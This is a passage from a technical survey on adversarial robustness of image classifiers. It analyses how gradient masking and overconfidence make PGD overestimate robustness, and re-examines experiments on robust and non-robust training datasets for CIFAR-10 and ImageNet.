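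They then attacked this network with APGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the network kept 100% accuracy even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. Accuracy at that budget fell to 0% when the loss was the difference between the two logits. At 8/255, however, accuracy was 100% with both losses, so the zero gradients hid no weakness that the second attack could find at that budget. The zero gradients mattered more for a ResNet-20 that had also trained on ambiguous marks. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 30.4% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit difference.

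Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant does not change a classifier's decisions but multiplies every margin. Croce and Hein used this to fix an attack on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective against the original model but became far more effective when they divided the logits by a constant.

### Why the sign helps

With the same $\nabla_x m$, the exact gradient at $m = 17$ is about 160,000 times smaller than at $m = 5$. An attack that moved in proportion to the gradient would barely change the image. FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the gradient's sign, so each pixel still moves by the full step, however small its gradient, unless that gradient is exactly zero. A pixel with a zero gradient doesn't move. A random start may move the image to a point where the gradient is not zero, but according to *Busting the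 Paper Ballot*, zeros were so common on the paper's networks that the attack could encounter them again after the first step.

Between these cases, rounding distorts the gradient without making it zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the relative error, which grows as the gradient shrinks, and proposes rescaling the logits so that the margin has a fixed size before the attack computes its loss. The bound assumes the same absolute error however small the gradient is. This fits the subtraction of 1 from $p_y$, but is pessimistic for most other operations, where the rounding error shrinks along with the number.

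Noise damages the sign even when the gradient is large. Suppose the attack moves every pixel by ε, $g_i$ is the true gradient at pixel $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the measured sign is correct. To first order, the expected increase in the loss is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|\,(2q_i - 1).$$

If the signs are right only half the time, the expected gain is zero. If normally distributed noise has a standard deviation ten times the size of $g_i$, the sign is right 54% of the time, and the attack keeps 8% of the gain it would have without noise. Averaging 10 independent measurements raises that share to 25%, and averaging 100 raises it to 68%. An attack with many steps also averages out some of the noise across its steps.

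Stochastic activation pruning, another of the nine ICLR defences, switches off randomly chosen neurons each time the network runs. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, summing ten gradients at each one, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. They trained one network whose softmax divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, then trained a second network at the same temperature on the first one's output probabilities. They set the temperature back to 1 when they deployed the second network. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists the method as a form of gradient masking that makes the gradient vanish numerically.

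In the two-class calculation, suppose the temperature is 100. If the network gives the true class a probability of only 54% during training, the margin between the logits is 0.17 after division by the temperature. When the network is used, the logits are no longer divided, so the margin is 17, which is large enough that the true-class coefficient rounds to zero. With a training probability of 73%, the margin in use is 100, and the whole gradient may vanish. An attacker who has the network can divide the logits by 100 again or use a loss that works on the logits directly. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with a logit-based loss soon afterwards.

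Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, found the same weakness in a defence that pushed a network's neurons towards the flat ends of their response curves. Their small three-layer network became far more resistant to FGSM, and they attribute this to numerical limits on computing the gradient. For one version of the network, they made the attack work again by scaling down the output layer's activations.

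These repairs work because dividing the logits by 100 does not move the decision boundary, which with two classes is the set of images where $m(x) = 0$. The margin changes more gradually near the boundary, but the distance from any image to the nearest adversarial example stays the same.

### Other routes to the boundary

If the model returns scores, an attacker can use SPSA, as Uesato and colleagues did against PixelDefend. To estimate the gradient, SPSA picks a random vector $v$ with entries ±1 and computes

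$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h}\;v,$$

then averages the result over many such vectors. The distance $h$ is finite, so the two test points can lie on different steps of a staircase such as thermometer encoding. If the returned probabilities are all rounded to 0 or 1, both losses may be identical and the estimate is zero. The attacker then needs the logits, or can fall back on the label alone. Halving the interval between the original image and a differently classified one locates a point on the boundary to within a millionth of their distance in 20 queries, and the attacker can search along the boundary from there for a point closer to the original.

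*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on several types of classical model and small neural network. PGD was stronger on all but one type, which the paper takes as evidence that only that type masks its gradients. The evidence that the other types don't mask theirs is weak, because most of the SPSA attacks averaged only 16 random vectors.

An attacker can also compute a perturbation on a substitute model that has ordinary gradients, then apply it to the target. The two models' decision boundaries only have to be similar near the image. Examples computed on a standard adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded network from 80% to 67%. If no suitable model is available, an attacker can train one on labels that the target returns.

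To save memory on phones and other small devices, engineers often "quantise" a network, which means they round its numbers to a few levels. The rounding step has a zero derivative almost everywhere, so the gradient disappears even if nobody intended a defence. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains that the attacker can use the full-precision version as a substitute, by computing the perturbation on that version and then applying the result to the quantised one.

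Transfer is usually the weaker method, because part of the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the substitute. An attacker who knows the defence can do better by replacing only the part that blocks the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. If a defence first processes the image with some function $g$ and then classifies it with $f$, and $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, the attacker runs the image through the real $g$ but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

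$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend this way. For thermometer encoding, whose output looks nothing like a pixel value, they replaced the step function with a smooth one when computing gradients. The approximation makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The real component has to stay in place when the model computes its answer. When they used the approximation there as well, the attack became much weaker, and it failed entirely against PixelDefend.

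The approximation can also be too crude. Defense-GAN searches for the image nearest to the input among those its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among these images. A perfect search would return them unchanged, but the actual search altered them enough to make the attack fail. Their approximate-gradient attack succeeded on only 45% of images, so the search's inaccuracy gave more protection than the principle behind the defence.

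### Masking that training produces

Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are training methods whose networks contain nothing that blocks a gradient. Zhang and Wang, who also wrote *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, introduced Feature Scattering in 2019. Its training attack pushes the internal features of a whole batch of images away from those of the clean batch without using any labels, which they chose partly to avoid label leaking. Adversarial Interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, trains on perturbed images with correspondingly altered labels. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, along with a method that adds unlabelled images to ordinary adversarial training:

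| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature Scattering | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 88.0% | 66.5% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% |

Under PGD, both methods beat adversarial training with unlabelled images, but under AutoAttack they were 18 points worse. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of no more than a few hundred images, but sampling error can't explain gaps this large. SPSA also failed to reveal the weakness. It doesn't use the model's gradient, but it still follows the local slope of the loss, so it can fail in the same way.

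The gradients of these two networks had not vanished, and were on average about twice as large as those of the network trained with unlabelled images. But they were a less reliable guide. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.48 for Feature Scattering and 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 0.68 for the other network. When Gomes followed the gradient away from the image in networks with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply at first and then quickly fell again.

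Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, suspect that label smoothing, which Feature Scattering also uses, can hide a model's weakness. Smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to $1-\delta$ and divides δ among the other classes. To test their suspicion, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a large random start and different amounts of smoothing. With the same training attack, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% without smoothing to about 75% at δ = 0.75. The effect shrank considerably when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

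Rounding is an unlikely explanation here. With δ = 0.75 and ten classes, the target is 25% for the true class and 8.3% for each of the others, so a network that matches it has a margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, far below 17. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing flattens the loss close to the training images and leaves the adversarial regions further out intact. Their mathematical argument is weaker than their experiment. They claim that smoothed labels always give smaller gradients with respect to the logits, but if the network gives the true class 99%, the gradient for that class has size 0.01 with ordinary labels and 0.74 with smoothed ones.

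Naseer and colleagues' attack optimises the perturbation on the defended network but takes guidance from a second network that does not mask its gradients. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack with much less computation.

Even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean inputs against robustness, can mask a model's gradients. *Auto-ART* cites Li and colleagues, who found that certain hyperparameters cause this masking, which leads to overestimates of robustness. A robustness result for one TRADES network therefore may not hold for another trained with different settings.

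## Does training on a robust dataset make a model robust?

A robust dataset changes only the training images, whereas most defences change the network or the way it learns. If this worked, anyone could get a robust model by training on these images in the ordinary way, without computing attacks on every batch. It would also support the theory that adversarial examples come from non-robust features, the patterns that an attacker can reverse.

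*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed this theory and tested it by building a robust version of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on this dataset were fairly robust to PGD. In 2022, Tsilivis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger perturbation budget in a different norm, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to almost zero. How much robustness remains depends on the norm, the budget and how the network was trained.

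### The 2019 dataset

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

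A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it selects features only by how well they predict the label on unperturbed images.

Ilyas and colleagues wanted training data in which only robust features were useful. They had no list of such features, so they took them from a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (pixels run from 0 to 1). The penultimate layer of this network produces the numbers from which the last layer computes the class, and they treated those numbers as the robust features. Writing $g(x)$ for the output of that layer, they made a new image $x_r$ for each training image $x$ by solving

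$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The search starts from another training image, picked at random, and changes its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps. The new image gets the label of $x$. If $x$ is a cat and the search starts from a truck, the result is labeled "cat", and its representation in the robust network is close to that of the original cat. Any non-robust patterns left over from the truck don't help predict the label, because the starting images are chosen independently of the labels.

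This reasoning assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues state, that matching $g$ does not affect any features outside the robust network's list. They could not enforce this because they had no access to those other features. The search might add non-robust patterns typical of cats to the image along with the robust ones.

They then trained networks on the new images in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using PGD with two ℓ2 budgets:

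| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images matched to a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second row is a control that uses the same procedure with a non-robust source network. It gives almost no robustness, so the robustness in the third row must come from the source network and not from the procedure. The robust dataset closes only 56% of the robustness gap between ordinary and adversarial training at ε = 0.25, and 31% at ε = 0.5.

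Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to differences between the training and test images. At ε = 0.25, their network kept 77.33% accuracy on the robust training images, 62.49% on test images altered by the same procedure, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. About half the drop is therefore ordinary overfitting, and the other half arises because the altered images differ from real ones.

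They also tried stronger attacks on the network. They ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, then used Carlini and Wagner's loss for 1,000 steps, and searched over step sizes for both. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% under both attacks. The Carlini–Wagner loss works on the logits, so an overconfident softmax would not have blocked it. But both attacks follow the network's gradients, so neither would find a weakness that the gradients don't lead to.

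### Optimising the images directly

The 2019 method copies features from a robust network and hopes that robustness follows. Tsilivis and colleagues developed adv-KIP, which optimises the training data for robustness itself:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f(x+\delta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}),\,y\big)\Big].$$

This is the adversarial training objective, but optimized over the training data instead of the network's parameters. Here $f(\cdot\,;\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ is the model trained on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$. Improving one pixel of one training image requires computing how a change in that pixel would affect the trained model. For a neural network, this would mean differentiating through the entire training process.

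Kernel regression avoids the problem, because its predictions follow directly from the training images $X_S$ and their labels $Y_S$:

$$f(x) = K(x, X_S)\,K(X_S, X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S .$$

The kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two images are, and the prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels. Tsilivis and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, $k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$. Under this kernel, two images are similar if the same small change to a network's weights would move its output on both in the same direction. If the layers are infinitely wide and the learning rate is small, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, and the formula gives the trained network's predictions.

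For CIFAR-10, adv-KIP starts with 40,000 ordinary images. In each round it draws another 10,000, attacks them with PGD through the formula above, and computes the loss on the attacked images. It then adjusts the pixels and labels of the 40,000 slightly to lower this loss. It runs for up to a few hundred rounds, stopping early if accuracy under attack stops rising on a held-out set.

With a kernel that corresponds to a three-layer fully connected network, the optimised images gave 60.14% accuracy on clean test images and 36.30% under PGD. The attack inside the loop is essential to this robustness. Kernel Inducing Points (KIP), the older method that adv-KIP is named after, optimises a small dataset only for clean accuracy, and its CIFAR-10 images gave at most 2.5% accuracy under FGSM.

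### PGD and AutoAttack disagree

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ordinary convolutional networks on the adv-KIP images. For comparison, they built their own version of the 2019 dataset, using a ResNet50 that had been through ℓ∞ adversarial training. They tested everything on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy under 20-step PGD and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack:

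| Network | 2019-type dataset | adv-KIP dataset | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN | 52.91% / 0.00% | 67.03% / 0.00% | 31.49% / 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 25.64% / 0.02% | 49.06% / 0.89% | 24.41% / 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 34.64% / 0.40% | 53.18% / 0.27% | 24.88% / 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 7.35% / 0.00% | 0.20% / 0.00% | 39.17% / 35.35% |

The simple CNN has three convolutional layers and one linear layer. Under PGD, it scores more than twice as high when trained on adv-KIP images as it does with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, adversarial training scores higher. The contrast is sharper on MNIST at ε = 0.3. There, a simple CNN trained on adv-KIP images scored about 97% under 40-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training scored 95.82% under PGD and 88.77% under AutoAttack.

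Two choices in the set-up made the PGD scores look better than they should. The adversarial training baseline used no data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), and it scored well below the 45.8% under 20-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues had reported for a larger network. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy under PGD. This rule will sometimes select a network with masked gradients, which make the attack fail, over one that is slightly robust.

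ResNet20 does not fit the pattern. Trained on adv-KIP images, it had the highest clean accuracy of the four networks, 81.53%, but PGD alone reduced its accuracy to 0.20%. Tsilivis and colleagues have no explanation, though they suggest that ResNet20 learns features unlike those that matter to a fully connected kernel. This cannot account for its poor result on the 2019-type images, which do not come from a kernel.

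The ResNet20 result also qualifies their claim that altered training data alone can mask a network's gradients, since the same images masked the gradients of three other networks but left ResNet20 vulnerable to plain PGD. ResNet20's gradients could still be masked in other settings. On the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues released, it scored 0.08% under ℓ∞ PGD but 35.71% under ℓ2 PGD at 128/255, and AutoAttack reduced the latter score to 0.19%.

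### Why PGD failed

Tsilivis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately. These are the results for the adv-KIP images, again at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Network | Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | Gradient of a logit-based loss | Search for the nearest boundary | Random search, no gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN | 66.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| AlexNet | 44.55% | 1.44% | 7.42% | 5.41% |
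| VGG11 | 48.81% | 0.63% | 6.33% | 9.06% |
| ResNet20 | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |

For the first three networks, only the cross-entropy attack, which uses the same loss as PGD, fails badly. The attack in the next column also follows gradients but succeeds almost every time. The gradients of the logits must therefore contain enough information to find adversarial examples, and most of it is lost when the softmax and the cross-entropy loss turn the logits into a single number. The simple CNN trained on the public 2019 dataset shows the same pattern, with 60.02% under the cross-entropy attack and at most 0.07% under the others.

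An overconfident network loses information in this way. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the simple CNN was extremely confident on nearly all test images, whether it had trained on adv-KIP or 2019-type data. With adv-KIP images its accuracy was only 72.10%, so it was extremely confident on most of the images it got wrong. After adversarial training, the same kind of network was less confident than its accuracy justified.

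They also tracked the average size of the input gradient during training, separately for images that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. Both the loss and the gradient gradually vanished on the correctly classified images and kept growing on the others. Overconfidence shrinks the gradient only where the network is right, because on a confident mistake the logit gradients pass through the loss at almost full strength. An attacker needs gradients only for the correctly classified images, since the others already count as errors. The average gradient over the whole test set could therefore still look large even though the gradients an attacker needs had vanished.

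The timing also fits. When the simple CNN trained on adv-KIP images, clean accuracy rose quickly, but accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this delay occurs because the kernel formula describes a network at the end of training. But the curves look much the same for the 2019-type dataset, which involved no kernel. Growing confidence is a simpler explanation. A network that already fits its training labels can keep lowering a tiny loss by enlarging its logits, which further shrinks the gradient available to PGD.

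Tsilivis and colleagues write that the network learns to "shatter the gradients" near correctly classified images. These gradients vanish rather than shatter, as Athalye and colleagues define the terms.

The dataset itself also seems to contribute. The gradients of the kernel model shrank while adv-KIP optimised the images. The optimiser can lower the loss by weakening the attack, as Tramèr and colleagues described for one-step adversarial training. Tsilivis and colleagues tried to improve adv-KIP by making the inner attack's loss independent of the scale of the logits. A simple CNN trained on the resulting images still scored 64.88% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Presumably the CNN became overconfident during its own training, which the inner attack does not control.

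Long training on any images may be enough to produce such confidence. These networks trained for up to 2,000 epochs without augmentation, and the main comparison is with adversarial training, not with a network that trained equally long on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The experiment therefore cannot separate the masking caused by the altered data from the masking caused by the training schedule.

### What survives at smaller budgets

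The 2019 claim concerned an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and the zeros above come from an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker moves all of them by 8/255, the total change has an ℓ2 length of

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

about seven times the original budget. Tsilivis and colleagues write that their findings amount to "shattering a long standing claim", but a fair test of that claim has to use its own norm and radius. They provide one for the public dataset, because 64/255 is almost exactly 0.25:

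| Network | PGD, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 64/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple CNN | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

The networks retain some robustness at the smaller radius. VGG11 keeps 26.33% accuracy under attack, far more than the 4.49% that Ilyas and colleagues measured for ordinary training, even though their attack was weaker. For the other three networks, the advantage is small enough that the difference in architecture could explain it. All four networks score well below the 48.20% in the original report.

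Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point to one likely reason. Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, which almost everyone uses on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues built a robust dataset from an ℓ2-robust network, trained ResNet-18 on it with different kinds of augmentation, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Augmentation | Clean | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 |
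| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With flips and crops, the AutoAttack score at ℓ2 0.5 is 19.49%. Ilyas and colleagues reported 21.85% for a similar kind of network at the same radius, using PGD, so the score is only slightly lower under a much stronger test. Augmentation more than doubled the AutoAttack score. Overconfidence inflates PGD scores, but AutoAttack includes attacks that overconfidence does not affect, so augmentation does more than prevent overconfidence.

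The gap between the two attacks nearly disappears in this set-up. Li and colleagues report 14.35% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a difference of about two points. Tsilivis and colleagues had found a difference of 53 points for the simple CNN. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a budget of ℓ∞ 4/255, half that of the earlier study.

The remaining explanation for the closed gap is the difference in the networks and their training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with augmentation, which gave it far less opportunity to become overconfident. The smaller radius doesn't explain the change, because the earlier simple CNN, trained on 2019-type images, still had a large gap at 4/255. It scored 0.02% under AutoAttack, while its PGD accuracy should have been at least the 52.91% it kept at 8/255, since the larger radius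 allows every change the smaller one does. The extra PGD steps don't explain it either, because AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack takes 100 steps and still left the simple CNN with 52.18% accuracy.

### Can data alone secure a model?

Even the best of these scores is far below what adversarial training achieves, and Li and colleagues conclude that changing the data is not enough. To support this, they also trained networks on the robust images without labels. The networks learned to give two altered copies of the same image similar representations (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling), or to remove noise (diffusion). Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and attacked the combined model at ℓ∞ 4/255.

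Every network trained on the robust images kept at least 79% of the clean accuracy that the same learning method reached on ordinary CIFAR-10, but the networks were not robust. When the images came from a network with supervised adversarial training, the lowest accuracy under attack among the four learning methods was 0.23%, and ordinary supervised learning gave 3.52%. When the images came from a network with contrastive adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 1.16% and 2.21%.

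In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues claimed robustness only for supervised learning, so taking the worst of four learning methods is a harder test than their claim requires. They also said that adversarial examples might have causes other than non-robust features. One method of building datasets failed, but a better one might work. Li and colleagues have better support for saying that nobody has yet extracted features from real images that make networks robust whichever way they learn.

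A linear classifier illustrates how a weakness can persist whatever the training images contain. Suppose that all the images, in training and in testing, lie in a subspace of the space of possible pixel values. Split the weights into $w = u + v$, where $u$ lies in the subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it. Then $w\cdot x = u\cdot x$ for every image, so $v$ has no influence on clean accuracy. But an attacker can leave the subspace, and with an ℓ2 budget of ε can lower the margin by

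$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert_2^2 + \lVert v\rVert_2^2}.$$

The gradient of the training loss with respect to $w$ is a weighted sum of the training images, so gradient descent leaves $v$ at its random initial value. No choice of training images within the subspace can remove this weakness. Adversarial training can reduce it because perturbed images leave the subspace. Weight decay can also reduce it because it shrinks all the weights.

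### Do non-robust features return?

In the linear example, $v$ depends on the random initialisation, so a perturbation that mainly exploits $v$ would fool one network but hardly affect another trained on the same images. A perturbation that exploits $u$ would fool both. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of difference to separate adversarial examples that change predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network.

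To tell them apart, they train four more networks with the same architecture and method but different random seeds, and average their output probabilities into $\tilde f$. For an original image $x$ with label $y$ and an adversarial version $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the attacked network labels $y_{\text{adv}}$, they compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y,\,y_{\text{adv}}}} .$$

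$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The denominator, the average distance between the outputs for clean images of the two classes, corrects for how confident the networks are. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the four networks' outputs about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class would. A value near 0 means that the outputs hardly change, so the example is a bug.

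Crawford and colleagues tested this idea by producing examples designed not to transfer to the other networks. When they applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these examples returned to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Examples with a low $JS_\Delta$ are therefore much more fragile, as one would expect if they exploit a quirk of one network.

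They then rebuilt the robust dataset from an adversarially trained ResNet50 and tested networks of that design with a 100-step targeted PGD attack:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 3/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

They did not run AutoAttack, so the 42.2% may be too high. Overconfidence is not the reason to distrust it, though. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class $o$. With two classes, the gradient of that loss is

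$$\nabla_x(-\log p_o) = p_y\,\big(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_o\big),$$

which is at full strength when the network gives the true class a probability $p_y$ close to 1. Under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the corresponding factor is $1-p_y$, which is close to 0. This attack therefore avoids the problem that defeated PGD in the 2022 experiments. The likelier weakness is that it aims at one wrong class per image and may miss an easier one. The 2.0% at 8/255 agrees with the near-zero AutoAttack scores of Tsilivis and colleagues.

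Crawford and colleagues expected bugs to explain the difference between 2.0% and 61.6%. Training on robust images might remove the non-robust features and leave the network exposed to bugs, from which adversarial training also protects it. If so, most successful attacks on the network would have a low $JS_\Delta$. They measured the share of successful adversarial examples below 0.10:

| Training | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
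| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| Adversarial, original images | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful adversarial examples against the robust-dataset network also affected the other four networks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had again learned non-robust features, even though its training images were supposed to contain none.

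In every row, the share of bugs falls as the budget grows, so a comparison at one budget partly reflects how far the attack could push each image past the decision boundary. It is more informative to compare the budgets at which fewer than one example in ten is a bug. That budget is between 5/255 and 8/255 for ordinary training, at most 8/255 for the robust dataset, and between 16/255 and 32/255 for adversarial training. The robust-dataset network is much closer to the ordinary one than to the adversarially trained one, as Crawford and colleagues claim.

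They also repeated the 2019 procedure with the robust-dataset network as the source. If that network used robust features, the new images should have looked like the training images whose representations they matched. Most instead looked like the images the search started from, as happens with a standard source network, though this was judged by eye from sample images and not measured. The accuracy gap was similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, where a ResNet18 trained on a robust dataset kept 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

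### Where the explanations conflict

Overconfidence explains why PGD missed so many adversarial examples in 2022, but not why those examples existed. Rescaling the logits changes a network's confidence without moving its decision boundary, so a confident network may or may not be robust. ResNet20 and the ResNet50 of Crawford and colleagues both had little robustness. Plain ℓ∞ PGD succeeded against ResNet20, and an attack that overconfidence does not block succeeded against the ResNet50 at 8/255.

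Li and colleagues argue that this lack of robustness arises because robust features leave a weakness in the model itself. Crawford and colleagues reply that the features did not stay robust, because what a network learns depends on how it processes an image as well as on what the image contains. Two functions $f$ and $f'$ can give the same value on every training image, and so be equally useful for fitting the labels, even if only $f$ keeps its value under perturbation. Ordinary training evaluates them only at the training images, so it does not directly favor $f$. Adversarial training also evaluates them at perturbed images $x+\delta$, where they differ.

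This reply implicitly concedes that ordinary training on altered images may not be enough. The remaining disagreement is about whether the weakness is specific to one network or common to all networks trained on the same images. At 8/255 the evidence favours a common weakness, while at 3/255 about 40% of the successful examples were bugs. But $JS_\Delta$ cannot show that a common weakness comes from the data. The four comparison networks have the same architecture and training method as the one under attack. If this architecture always produces a particular weakness, an example that exploits it would fool all five networks, and the metric would count it as a feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold for every architecture and dataset.

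## Can data said to hold only non-robust features leak robust ones?

The robust dataset was half of the evidence Ilyas and colleagues offered for their theory. For the other half, they built two versions of a training set in which only non-robust features were supposed to predict the labels. Networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary test images, but robust features leaked into one of the versions and may account for part of that success.

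### Two sets of mislabelled images

For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$. They then used 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary trained network $C$ to find

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le 0.5} L_C(x',t),$$

and stored the result with the label $t$. A person still sees the original object, so almost every label looks wrong.

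In the random-label version, $t$ is drawn at random from all ten classes. A tenth of the images keep their true label by chance, but $t$ is independent of $y$, so nothing in the picture predicts $t$ before the attack. In the shifted-label version, every class takes the label of the next class on the list, so all cats become "deer" and all dogs become "frog".

They trained fresh networks on each version in the ordinary way and tested them on clean, correctly labelled images. They did the same for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal:

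| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment was meant to test whether adversarial examples only exploit bugs (World 1) or also change features that help to classify new images (World 2). In World 1, a network trained on the perturbations would learn patterns that mean nothing in real photographs and would fail on the clean test set. The networks did not fail, so at least some perturbations must contain useful features.

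Calling those features non-robust takes a further assumption, namely that a small perturbation cannot change the robust features enough to matter.

### How a robust feature gets in

Ilyas and colleagues had already noted that with random labels, the attack could leave robust features slightly correlated with $t$. Engstrom and colleagues later illustrated this with a toy case. Suppose there are two classes, cats ($y=+1$) and dogs ($y=-1$), and a single feature $f$ that equals $y$. An attacker who can move $f$ by 0.1 cannot reverse it, so it is robust. Now give each image a random label $t=\pm1$ and let the attack push the feature towards it, so that $f' = f + 0.1\,t$. Then

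$$\mathbb{E}[f't] = \mathbb{E}[ft] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[t^2] = 0 + 0.1 .$$

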